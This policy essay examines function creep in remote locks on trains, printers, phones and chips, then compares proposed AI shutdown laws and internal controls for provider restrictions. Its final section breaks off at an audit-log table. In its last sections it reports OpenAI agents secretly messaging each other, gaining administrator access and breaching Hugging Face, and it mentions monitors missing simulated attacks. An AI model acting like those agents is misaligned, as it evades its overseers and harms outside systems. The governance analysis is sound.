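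Function creep is the gradual use of a system for purposes it was not built for. For example, a city might install cameras to charge drivers for entering the centre, then let the police use them to look for stolen cars, and later for anybody they want to find. Each step looks small, but the city ends up with a different system. In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops (2021) noted that hundreds of publications used the term every year, although nobody had written a paper about the concept. He defined it as a change in what a data-processing system is properly meant to do, one that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. "Imperceptibly" matters because people cannot object to a change they have not noticed.

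An essay from the AI Now Institute argues that such definitions wrongly treat function creep as an exception, because the ability to take on new functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. AI classifiers have this ability. Anthropic retrained its biology classifier by rewriting the rules for what it should block, and a company could write rules about competitors the same way. But this shows only that function creep would be easy.

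### Trains that would not start

In spring 2022 SPS, an independent Polish workshop, was servicing the first of eleven Newag-built Impuls trains for Lower Silesian Railways. According to London Reconnections, SPS had won the tender for the maintenance these trains need after a million kilometres. That year four of the trains would not start, Railway Technology reported.

Hackers from the group Dragon Sector helped get a train running again, then announced that they had found undocumented locking code in its software. They said the code stopped a train when it was in an independent workshop or had travelled a million kilometres, according to Rollingstock World's *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. Newag, the manufacturer, denies this. According to RailTarget, Newag says that the repair company SPS could not do the repairs and invented a conspiracy, and that outsiders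 caused the faults by interfering with the software.

Newag sued SPS and the hackers in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, seeking €1.37 million, and SPS prepared a counterclaim. Polish competition authorities and prosecutors also took up the case. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reported that Newag demanded that the operator withdraw the repaired trains from service. A manufacturer might reasonably worry about altered software on a passenger train, but the demand would also have made using an independent workshop pointless.

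Other operators of Newag trains reported similar experiences, which makes a mistake by one workshop a less likely explanation. A lock in a train that only Newag had serviced would be better evidence, because outsiders could not have put it there. If the hackers are right, though, the lock was aimed at competing workshops from the start and never had a safety purpose, so this was not function creep.

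### Printers that reject other companies' ink

In September 2016, some HP printer owners found that cartridges from other companies no longer worked. HP had included a feature called "dynamic security", either before sale or in a later update to the printers' firmware (their built-in software). Fortune (2016) reported that HP's chief operating officer, Jon Flaxman, admitted the company had not explained the feature properly, and that HP promised an optional update to remove it.

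HP nevertheless kept using dynamic security on other printers. ChannelNews' *HP Blocks Third-Party Printer Ink With Firmware Update* quotes HP's reasons, which include the quality of customers' experience, the "integrity of our printing systems" and the company's intellectual property. According to the error message, the printer accepts new or reused cartridges with an HP chip, so it is checking who made the chip. It could therefore accept a badly refilled cartridge with an HP chip and reject an excellent one without it. That fits protecting HP's ink sales much better than protecting print quality.

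HP has since been fined or agreed to compensate customers over the feature in several countries. Italy's competition authority fined HP €10 million in 2020, and HP agreed to pay American customers $1.5 million the same year, according to Euroconsumers, a consumer group that reached its own settlement with HP in 2022. In Australia, where HP had sold about 220,000 of the affected printers, it promised to compensate customers it had not told about the restriction (ACCC's *HP to compensate printer customers*).

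HP still uses updates to block cartridges. Under a 2025 American settlement over a 2020 update, owners of certain LaserJet models can decline or remove dynamic security, the feature that does the blocking. TechSpot's *HP settles lawsuit over ink-blocking printer update* reports that HP admitted no wrongdoing, paid nothing to most affected customers, and kept the restriction on most of its printers. Most product pages now warn that an update may block cartridges that used to work. RTM World's *HP Escapes Monetary Penalties in Class-Action Settlement* adds that HP's ink subscribers have to accept automatic updates.

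The payments may have been too small. If blocking other cartridges earned HP a hypothetical extra $20 per printer, the 220,000 Australian printers alone would bring in $4.4 million.

### Apple's tracking rules

Apple's case is closest to the AI disputes because the regulator accepted that the control had a good purpose. Since April 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask permission before tracking users across other companies' apps and websites for advertising. If a user refuses, the app cannot get the identifier that makes such tracking possible.

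France's competition authority fined Apple €150 million in March 2025 for the way it applied this rule. According to Autorité de la concurrence's *Targeted advertising*, Apple's method was neither necessary nor proportionate, though the authority did not object to the aim of protecting privacy. Apple's prompt did not meet the requirements of French privacy law, so app publishers had to show a second one. Users therefore had to consent to tracking twice, although a single refusal was enough to block it. Apple at first showed no prompt for its own data collection, and later showed only one.

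A second prompt can reduce the share of users who give permission. If 60% of users accept the first prompt and 80% of those accept the second, the publisher gets permission from 48% of users, while Apple gets it from 60% with its single prompt. Small publishers suffered most because they depended on data from elsewhere, while large companies such as Meta and Google had plenty of their own.

The strongest evidence against Apple came from France's privacy regulator, the CNIL. It said a small change to Apple's prompt could make the second prompt unnecessary without weakening users' protection. The extra burden on publishers therefore didn't improve privacy, though this doesn't prove that Apple designed it to hurt them.

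Advertising and media associations complained in October 2020, before the rule took effect. The authority declined to suspend the rule, and fined Apple more than four years after the complaint. Capital Brief reported that the authority did not order specific changes and left it to Apple to comply. *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency* reports that Apple appealed, and that in April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the associations from the case, with the merits still undecided.

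### Intel's paid features

In 2021 Intel announced a way to sell server processors with some features switched off, which it later named Intel On Demand. Customers could pay to activate accelerators, parts of the chip that speed up particular kinds of work (TechSpot). Intel never claimed a safety purpose for the lock. The arrangement is the versioning that Varian described, except that the customer can upgrade without replacing the product.

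On Demand seems to have failed commercially. Intel archived its public software for the scheme in November 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* took this as a sign that development had ended. TechInsights' *It's On Demand and Nobody Asked for It* had predicted that the scheme would fail because of paperwork, since small buyers would not want the administrative cost and large ones did not need the upgrades. After a hostile reaction, Intel had also withdrawn an earlier scheme that sold codes to unlock extra features in one processor model, according to TechRadar.

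Intel's customers knew about the restriction before they bought and could choose another processor, while HP's first affected customers learned about theirs only after paying for their printers.

### The same lock as a safety measure

Safety researchers have proposed chips that work in much the same way. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank whose plan for licensed chips came up earlier, wanted a security module on every advanced data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip if its firmware was out of date, or if the rules required an operating licence and it had expired. According to CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), this could make smuggled chips useless and later help to enforce international agreements on AI. CNAS compared the licence to those that unlock commercial software.

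*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how such a licence could work.

1. The issuer writes a licence for one chip, identified by a number that the owner cannot change. The licence has its own serial number and permits a fixed amount of work. The issuer signs it with a secret cryptographic key.
2. The chip checks the signature with a matching public key in protected memory. It rejects licences for other chips and old licences that someone tries to use again.
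3. A meter on the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles, the regular steps in which a processor operates.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

A chip that runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up a licence for 3.9 quadrillion cycles in about 30 days of constant work. The issuer could therefore stop a smuggled chip within a month by not renewing the licence, even if the chip had no internet connection.

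The paper names Intel On Demand as a licensing system already in commercial use. Intel's technical notes describe certificates that let someone verify the processor's state and metered use, information a safety regulator would also want.

| | Safety licence | Intel On Demand |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues it | A regulator or the manufacturer | Intel |
| How to get one | Follow export rules or other conditions | Pay |
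| What happens without one | The whole chip slows down or stops | The extra features stay off |

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that Intel's approach "could be repurposed for licensing compute access". A system for licensing compute access could just as easily be turned back to commercial use. An issuer that can refuse a licence to a smuggler can also refuse one to a customer who will not pay a higher price, and the chip would respond in the same way. The important choice is therefore who holds the signing key. CNAS allowed for either a regulator or the manufacturer to hold it, but a manufacturer would have an obvious commercial use for it.

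Supporters of chip controls have noticed that the controls could benefit manufacturers commercially. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that some customers train AI on Nvidia's gaming chips, in breach of its terms, perhaps because those chips cost less than data-centre chips. Monitoring could help a chip company stop this and "segment the market". The paper presents this as a reason for companies to accept such controls, and it may well persuade them. But the same benefit would give manufacturers a reason to extend the controls beyond what safety requires.

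A licence may not need new hardware. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimates that existing chips with three common security features could support one within a year, and that Nvidia's H100 appears to have all three. The manufacturer would add the lock through firmware, as HP did with its printers, though a determined attacker could defeat a firmware lock more easily than one built into new hardware.

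### Nvidia's objections

In August 2025 Nvidia rejected proposals for switches that could remotely disable its chips. David Reber, in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, called such a switch a gift to hackers and a single point of failure. He cited the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence reduced trust in such systems.

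Reber mainly criticised switches that work without the owner's knowledge. CNAS had proposed an open licence and said that its plan needed no back doors, so his criticism largely does not apply to it. He also mentioned the Nvidia chips in medical scanners and air-traffic systems, but CNAS wanted licences mainly for data-centre chips.

The single-point-of-failure argument is harder to answer. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue licences for smuggled chips, and an attacker who disabled the licence issuer could stop lawful chips as their licences ran out. CNAS accepted that existing security features were not strong enough to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access, and estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to fix this.

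Foreign customers are less likely to buy a chip that someone in the United States can turn off, so Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, though its security concerns may still be valid.

Congress has been considering a milder measure, the Chip Security Act. It would require location checks on exported chips but no kill switch, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the March 2026 version, which would let the Commerce Department choose between methods such as site inspections and signals from the chip.

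Nvidia's industry association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia had already built optional software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would tighten its export safeguards, as its chief executive prepared to answer Congress's questions about chips that had reached China (CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* (2026)).

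Location checks could become a case of function creep. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that they could simply inform regulators, or work with other controls that disable a chip in a forbidden country. If Congress required only the checks, a later administration might see disabling chips as a small addition. CNAS considered this flexibility an advantage because a government could install the features now and decide later when to use them. That would save time in an emergency, but the lock would be in place before anyone had agreed on its limits.

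### A lock that the owner controls

Reber denied that phone features such as remote wipe are a model for a chip switch, because they are optional and the user controls them. This difference helps explain why phone theft locks are still used mainly against theft. The owner decides when to lock a stolen phone and make it useless to the thief, so the manufacturer has little opportunity to use that decision against a competitor, although it may sell a few more phones because locked ones are hard to resell.

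CNAS (2024) used Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks, as an example of a well-designed control. The module helps deter theft and prevents the installation of unauthorised apps. Blocking these apps protects users from malicious software, but it also gives Apple more control over which companies can reach its customers.

### What the disputed controls had in common

These examples cannot show how often companies abuse remote locks. The four disputed or unpopular ones attracted attention because something went wrong, and the theft lock is included because it worked. Estimating how common abuse is would also require knowing how many products have remote locks. None of the four is a clear case of a lock introduced for safety and later used for profit. HP comes closest, because it changed printers that people already owned, but its stated reasons included protecting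 its own intellectual property.

The comparison is more useful for finding the conditions in which a lock becomes a problem.

| Control | Who operates it | Whom it hinders | Can the owner refuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newag's trains, on the hackers' account | The manufacturer | Competing workshops | No |
| HP's dynamic security | The manufacturer | Competing ink suppliers | On some models |
| Apple's tracking rule | The manufacturer | App publishers that sell advertising, as Apple does | Users can refuse tracking, but publishers cannot refuse the rule |
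| Intel On Demand | The manufacturer | Nobody directly | Yes, by not paying for the extra features |
| A phone's theft lock | The owner | Thieves | Yes |

In the first three rows, the company operating the control competed with the businesses it hindered. Anthropic was in the same position when it limited Fable 5's help with building frontier models. Secrecy made matters worse for HP's customers but was not essential, since critics knew about Apple's tracking rule six months before it took effect.

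The remedies that worked best gave someone other than the manufacturer a way around the lock. Owners of the LaserJets covered by the 2025 settlement can use other brands' cartridges again, and the Polish operator got a train back because outsiders could examine its software. But outsiders may need legal protection before they will do such work, as Newag's lawsuit shows. Warnings on HP's product pages help new buyers choose another printer but don't help people who already own an HP. Customers' refusal to pay seems to have worked against Intel, but it would be less effective against the seller of the only model that can do a certain job.

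The most successful of these remedies are hard to apply to hosted AI models. A printer owner can decline an update and keep the old version, but an AI customer has no copy to keep. Outsiders also cannot reverse-engineer the provider's software as the hackers did with the train's, so they depend much more on the provider's records.

### "Strictly necessary and proportionate"

The EU's Digital Markets Act of 2022 turns the main lesson of the Apple case into a rule for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. A gatekeeper must let users install apps and app stores from other companies. It may still take measures to protect the integrity of its device or operating system, but they must be "strictly necessary and proportionate", and the gatekeeper has to justify them.

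The French authority judged Apple under ordinary competition law, which can also apply to AI suppliers, but the CNIL's advice shows how someone could apply the stricter test. The CNIL compared Apple's prompt with a slightly different one and asked whether users would lose any protection. This avoids the hard question of what Apple intended. Whether a control passes the test doesn't depend on whether the company sincerely wanted to protect people or also made money.

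HP's chip check would probably fail if the act covered printers, because HP could instead warn owners about unfamiliar cartridges and let them judge the quality. A phone's theft lock would probably pass, because a milder measure, such as a message asking for the phone's return, would deter few thieves.

The act lists cloud computing and virtual assistants among its services but has no separate category for AI models, so being a leading AI company does not make a provider a gatekeeper. The test is still a useful standard for the AI cases. Within two days of criticism, Anthropic stopped concealing its limit on model development but kept the limit, which suggests the concealment was not strictly necessary.

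## Deciding in advance what permits a shutdown

France fined Apple almost four years after Apple's tracking rule took effect, so app publishers had to follow the rule while officials decided whether it was justified. A law or contract can settle part of that question in advance by defining a trigger, an event that must happen before anyone may use a shutdown or access control. The trigger is external if the person who decides whether it has happened gains nothing from the restriction.

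American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close. Anyone can check the index, the halt covers every trader, and it ends automatically, so an exchange could not use the rule to shut out one trader. AI has no equivalent of the index, so a law on AI shutdowns has to describe dangerous events in words, and somebody has to judge whether a real event fits the description.

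The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down an AI system after certain incidents. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026.

### Which companies and which controls

The bill covers an AI system if developing it took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, the company offers it to others, and the company and its affiliates together earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

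Read literally, the revenue test excludes new models. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went on sale in June 2026, so neither had any revenue in 2025. A court might instead count revenue from all of a company's covered models, and the Secretary could change the definition, which the bill requires the department to update every year. But as written, the law might not cover a model in its first months, when its maker knows least about it.

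Covered companies would have to keep the ability to do four things.

1. Stop the system from producing answers.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that the company or the Secretary identifies as risky. The risk can be of a covered incident, a breach of the law or a breach of the system's terms of service.
4. Shut the system down.

Providers of hosted models can already do all of this, so the bill would mainly turn an existing ability into a duty. The bill also lists milder steps, such as throttling, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) says the bill establishes a framework of graduated responses, but its text only requires the Secretary to consider one.

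### The four kinds of incident

The Secretary may give an order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. Companies must report such incidents within 15 days of learning of them.

| Kind of incident | How serious it must be |
|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down | No minimum |
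| Conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, causing deaths or economic damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million |
| The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | No minimum |
| The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario") | No minimum |

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws, or during "other structured testing".

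The fourth kind is very broad. The bill's examples include a system that disobeys an instruction in a high-stakes setting, changes its own safety restrictions, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. Rozen (2026), in the Reuters article *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, summarised it as a "risky action" that the developer did not intend, but the definition does not require any risk. Suppose a provider's agents carry out 100 million tasks a day, and in one task out of 10 million an agent disregards an instruction in a high-stakes setting. That would produce ten covered incidents a day, so an official who wanted to shut the provider down for another reason could cite an incident on any day.

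The definition could even cover a safety refusal. If an agency runs Claude and it refuses a military task because Anthropic trained it to, the developer intended the refusal but the operator did not. The bill does not specify whose intention counts, which is a serious omission given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

### Testing the trigger on the events of 2026

Lieu's office said the bill addresses two recent incidents, the OpenAI models' attack on Hugging Face and the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It said the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" in the second case. Neither incident clearly meets the bill's trigger.

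Under this trigger, the government would probably have had to wait for a real case before issuing the June directive. The directive followed a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but nobody reported that the model had killed anyone, caused $100 million of damage or resisted a shutdown. Officials might have argued that a model tricked into helping an attacker pursues a goal its developer did not intend, but the evidence came from research at Amazon, which probably counts as structured testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described what foreign intelligence services could do with the models, not anything they had done. The other reported worry, a partner's links to China, concerned who had access, not how the model behaved.

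OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face "occurred during an internal evaluation". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes structured testing. The department could reply that red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place in a controlled environment, and that Hugging Face's computers were not part of one. That argument might fail because the bill also excludes "other structured testing" without defining it.

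It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the model involved. Broadband Breakfast, citing Roll Call, says OpenAI had not released the model, but Lieu's office identifies it as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on general sale by 9 July. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain why the bill fits the incident so poorly.

Excluding testing makes sense because testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, and a company that risked a shutdown whenever they succeeded would test less. The bill could keep that protection and still cover the attack on Hugging Face if it excluded only what happens inside a test and counted any unauthorised effect on outside computers.

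### After an order

An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users how the order may affect them and confirm that it has complied. The department checks compliance through an audit, inspection or similar means. It must also report to Congress on its finding, the actions it ordered and the company concerned. The bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require the department to publish it.

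The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request is considered refused. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

On this timetable, Anthropic could have had an answer to the 12 June order by 19 June, a week before Lutnick first eased the order, but the answer would have come from the official who gave it. The bill sets no deadline for the court. The same court ruled on the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic more than six months after the Pentagon made it, so an 18-day shutdown could easily end before a judge considered it. The bill gives this right of appeal only to the company, so the customer with Canadian employees who sued over the June order would have needed other legal grounds.

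Non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom of information laws. This makes sense for details of a weakness that attackers could exploit. The exemption would not cover the order or the government's reasoning, but much of the evidence would probably be in the company's incident report, so a customer or rival who doubted the stated reason for the order would have trouble checking it.

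A company that breaks the rules could face fines of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company that barely meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine is roughly 15 times that. One that earns $10 billion a year takes in about $27 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine than comply. The department could then ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

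### What the bill leaves open to misuse

The bill restrains the Secretary but not providers. A provider could still suspend any customer at any time for its own reasons, and the law would require it to keep the means to do so.

The reference to terms of service makes this worse, because those terms can include commercial rules as well as safety rules. They ban writing malware, for example, but they can also ban building competing services, a rule Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking. A federal safety law would therefore require providers to maintain a control that they also use against competitors. The law would let the Secretary identify accounts that might breach a company's terms, and an emergency order could include suspending those accounts if that was proportionate to the incident.

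The clause might change little in practice, because providers can already suspend accounts for breach of terms. But it would let a provider describe a commercial cutoff as using a federally required safety control. Congress could remove most of the problem by deleting the reference to terms of service, since the clause would still cover a risk of harm or a breach of the law.

A larger gap is that the bill leaves every other power in place. If it had been law in June and Lutnick had been unable to show a covered incident, he could still have sent the same export-control letter, with no defined trigger and no 48-hour appeal. An official with a weak case would choose the older law over the new procedure. To prevent this, the bill would need a sentence making its procedure the only way to order the shutdown of a covered model, perhaps with an exception for wartime.

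Supporters expect the bill to help companies commercially. Mark Beall, who runs the AI Policy Network, compared shutdown controls to the brakes that let cars go fast, and predicted that developers who have them will win customers. He may be right about customers who worry that an AI agent will malfunction. But customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June have more reason to worry about who else can trigger a shutdown.

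The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If Congress doesn't, he will have to introduce it again.

### Britain's proposals

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed emergency powers as an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The campaign group ControlAI, which also supports Lieu's bill, worked on the proposal with Sobel, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would let a minister order the shutdown of an AI system or a whole data centre. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things.

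1. Something has compromised an important computer network.
2. An AI system caused or contributed to this, whether by itself or because someone misused it.
3. The compromise carries a reasonable likelihood of a catastrophe, such as large-scale disruption of essential services or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This trigger is better than the American one because it requires a severe danger in every case, which rules out the trivial incidents that could satisfy Lieu's bill. It also lets the government act before deaths or damage occur. The June directive would have failed this test too, because nobody had reported a compromised network.

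Sobel's remedy is much cruder, since closing a data centre could also cut off a hospital or bank that keeps its records there. His safeguards partly make up for this. The minister must report the reasons to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. If officials suspect an offence and close premises or turn off systems themselves, the operator can go to the High Court, which may cancel the measure or order compensation. Because it might have to pay compensation, a government would have a reason to hesitate that Lieu's bill does not give it.

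The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords, calling them a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government refused, and the Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to Lloyd (2026) in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. The reason given to the BBC was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That argument is good when an attacker runs the model abroad, but weaker when an AI agent malfunctions inside a British power company.

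The government was meanwhile seeking a different power that could have a similar effect on such a company. Its amendments in the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments* (2026) would let a minister forbid a provider of essential services from using a particular supplier's product. The minister would have to judge that a risk to national security "arises or could arise" from the product and that the order is necessary and proportionate, but no incident would need to have occurred. The minister would normally have to consult the supplier and publish a notice with reasons, but could skip both on grounds of national security.

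In October the government proposed further powers over AI. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim is to learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that ministers would get very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world, with Parliament due to debate the clause only on 26 October. Smith also warns that Britain depends on foreign models, and cites research finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases there compared with the United States. A broad power can therefore reduce access to models even if no minister uses it.

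### The European Union's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and, where "necessary and appropriate", request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. A provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

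The act contains something close to an external trigger. A panel of independent scientists, who neither sell the model nor decide what happens to it, can alert the Commission when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. But the Commission can act without an alert, so the panel can prompt cases but does not prevent unjustified ones. The Commission can order measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, but the act does not set that condition for a recall.

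| | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must have happened | One of four kinds of incident | A compromised network and a likely catastrophe | No particular incident |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A British minister | The European Commission |
| Strongest measure | Shutdown of the AI system | Shutdown of a data centre | Recall from the EU market |
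| When it ends | No fixed date | For a data centre, after an incident report and repairs | No fixed date |
| Status | In committee in late November 2026 | Government rejected the idea in September 2026 | Commission able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026 |

In all three, a political authority both decides whether the conditions are met and gives the order. That protects customers from a provider that would profit from a restriction, but gives less protection against a government that wants to punish a provider.

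### How broad should a trigger be?

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, want governments to build an off switch for dangerous AI development. Their research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), includes the open question of how to prevent illegitimate use of the switch.

A narrow trigger restrains officials but can miss a danger that its drafters did not foresee. It can also make them wait too long. If the damage from an incident starts at $1 million and doubles every day, it reaches $16 million after four days and $128 million after seven. Officials who had to wait for damage to pass $100 million, as part of Lieu's bill requires, would act three days later than under a $10 million threshold, after another $112 million of damage. A broad trigger avoids the delay but gives officials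 more opportunities to act for reasons other than safety.

Part of the answer is to require less evidence for short, mild measures than for long, severe ones. Suppose a suspected danger would cause $1 billion of harm if real, and that a full shutdown costs customers $20 million a day, while blocking one ability costs them $2 million. A measure is worth taking if the probability of the danger multiplied by $1 billion exceeds the measure's total cost. The table assumes each measure would prevent the harm, and leaves out the cost of extending the measure if the danger proves real.

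| First measure | Cost to customers | Probability of danger that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Block one ability for 3 days | $6 million | 0.6% or more |
| Shut down for 3 days | $60 million | 6% or more |
| Shut down for 18 days | $360 million | 36% or more |

A credible report like Amazon's might justify the first measure, or even the second, but only a confirmed finding would justify the third. The law could therefore have a broad trigger for the first few days and a narrow one for anything longer.

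Graduated steps can also make misuse easier. A full shutdown hurts the provider and angers all its customers, but limiting a few accounts can damage one rival without attracting much attention. A law should therefore treat a measure as mild only if it applies equally to everyone, or if the accounts it singles out were involved in the incident.

Automatic expiry makes officials justify a restriction again, but only if the restriction itself expires. Under the British government's amendments, a minister could, in urgent cases, make regulations adding new kinds of organisation to those that can receive orders about suppliers. The regulations would lapse after 28 days unless both Houses approved them, but orders the minister had already given would remain valid, and the minister could make new regulations. Longer parliamentary breaks also don't count towards the 28 days, so regulations made just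 before a six-week summer recess could last 70 days.

A better rule would count every day toward the order's expiry and require new evidence to renew it. The drawback is that a patient attacker could wait for the order to expire, though officials could renew it if they could still show the danger.

Expiry also does not prevent a short restriction at a damaging moment, such as a three-day outage just before a company sells shares to the public. The main protection against that is rapid review by someone other than the official who gave the order. American courts face a similar problem with temporary restraining orders, which a judge can issue without hearing the other side. Such an order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it for good reason or the other side agrees to an extension. If the same limit had applied to the June directive, the government would have had to defend the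 shutdown by 26 June.

Secret evidence makes a quick hearing harder. Clement-Jones offered a model for handling it in an amendment on penalties under the British bill. A tribunal would decide the case on its merits, not just check whether the minister had followed the law. If the company were excluded from part of the hearing for national security reasons, an appointed representative would argue for its interests there.

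A tribunal like that could have tested the June directive's central claim, that the weakness in Fable 5 gave foreign attackers something important. Anthropic said other models could do the same, and an independent expert with access to Amazon's and Anthropic's records could probably have checked that within days.

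## Records, divided authority and outside review

An outside expert can check the reason for a restriction within days only if the provider recorded its reason and evidence at the time. Statutory triggers and appeals would not produce such records for most restrictions, because providers suspend accounts and turn down applicants on their own authority. A provider can make these decisions easier to check by dividing them among people with different interests and keeping a record that none of them can change without being detected.

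### Who decides what

Separation of functions means giving different people the power to propose, approve, carry out and review a restriction. Many companies already do this with payments, which one employee approves and another makes. An AI provider could divide these powers as follows:

| Job | Who does it | Limit on that person's power |
|---|---|---|
| Declare an incident | The safety officer on duty | Can restrict access for 24 hours at most |
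| Approve a longer restriction | A compliance officer | Can act only on a declared incident |
| Carry it out | A platform engineer | Cannot change its scope or length |
| Restore access | A second compliance officer, who did not approve the restriction | Cannot impose a new one |
| Review the file afterwards | An outside auditor | Takes no part in live decisions |

OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests why somebody has to be responsible for the first job. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, its agents began leaving each other messages on an internal server in May. Staff opened a security incident on 5 July, after the server failed, but the agents broke into Hugging Face six days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI has since promised to define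 which behaviour staff must escalate, and who may pause an activity or let it resume.

Employees and customers should be able to report incidents too, because automatic monitors miss many of them. Axios reported that Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each, and that the monitoring missed half of them all ten times.

The July events also support having a second officer decide whether to restore access. OpenAI's staff brought a rebuilt server online about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They had closed the route the agents had used to become administrators, but within two days the agents were using the new server to reach the internet. A second officer might also have missed this. But people rebuilding a system under pressure want it running again, so someone else should check for routes they left open.

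Sales staff and account managers should hold none of these jobs, because they may want to spare a large customer or punish one that is about to leave. Nor should managers of the provider's own products, who gain if a competing toolmaker loses access.

American energy regulation has a working precedent. A company that owns power lines and also trades electricity could favour its own traders when rivals ask to use the lines. *The Standards of Conduct for Transmission Providers Include Three Primary Rules*, from the federal energy regulator FERC, summarises the rules against this. Network and marketing staff must work independently, nobody may pass private network information to marketing staff, and the company must publish information that helps outsiders detect favouritism. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standards of Conduct* (2022), marketing staff may not have better access to the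 control centre than any other customer. If the company waives one of its terms of service for an affiliate, it must generally post a notice within one business day and keep a record for five years.

The energy rules still let marketing employees discuss a specific request they have made. An AI provider could copy this. For example, if an account manager knows that a customer had scheduled a security test that looks like an attack, the manager could tell the safety officer in writing, but would learn only what the customer is entitled to learn about the investigation.

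A company with 20 employees cannot fill all these posts separately. It could let one engineer declare an incident and carry out the restriction, as long as someone else approves any extension. At a company of any size, the chief executive can pressure everyone listed in the table. Separating the posts makes that pressure less likely to succeed, because several people would have to go along with a false reason for the restriction. Separation works better if the board, rather than the chief executive, appoints and dismisses the compliance officers.

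### One restriction, from alarm to restoration

Imagine a provider that sells a hosted model and its own coding tool. One of its customers, Alder, makes a competing tool. On a Monday morning, a classifier flags 340 requests from Alder's account that seem to be for testing stolen passwords on a hospital's servers. The duty officer reads a sample, declares an incident and tells an engineer to block cybersecurity requests from the API key involved. The officer then adds this entry to the audit log.

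| Field | Entry 41 |
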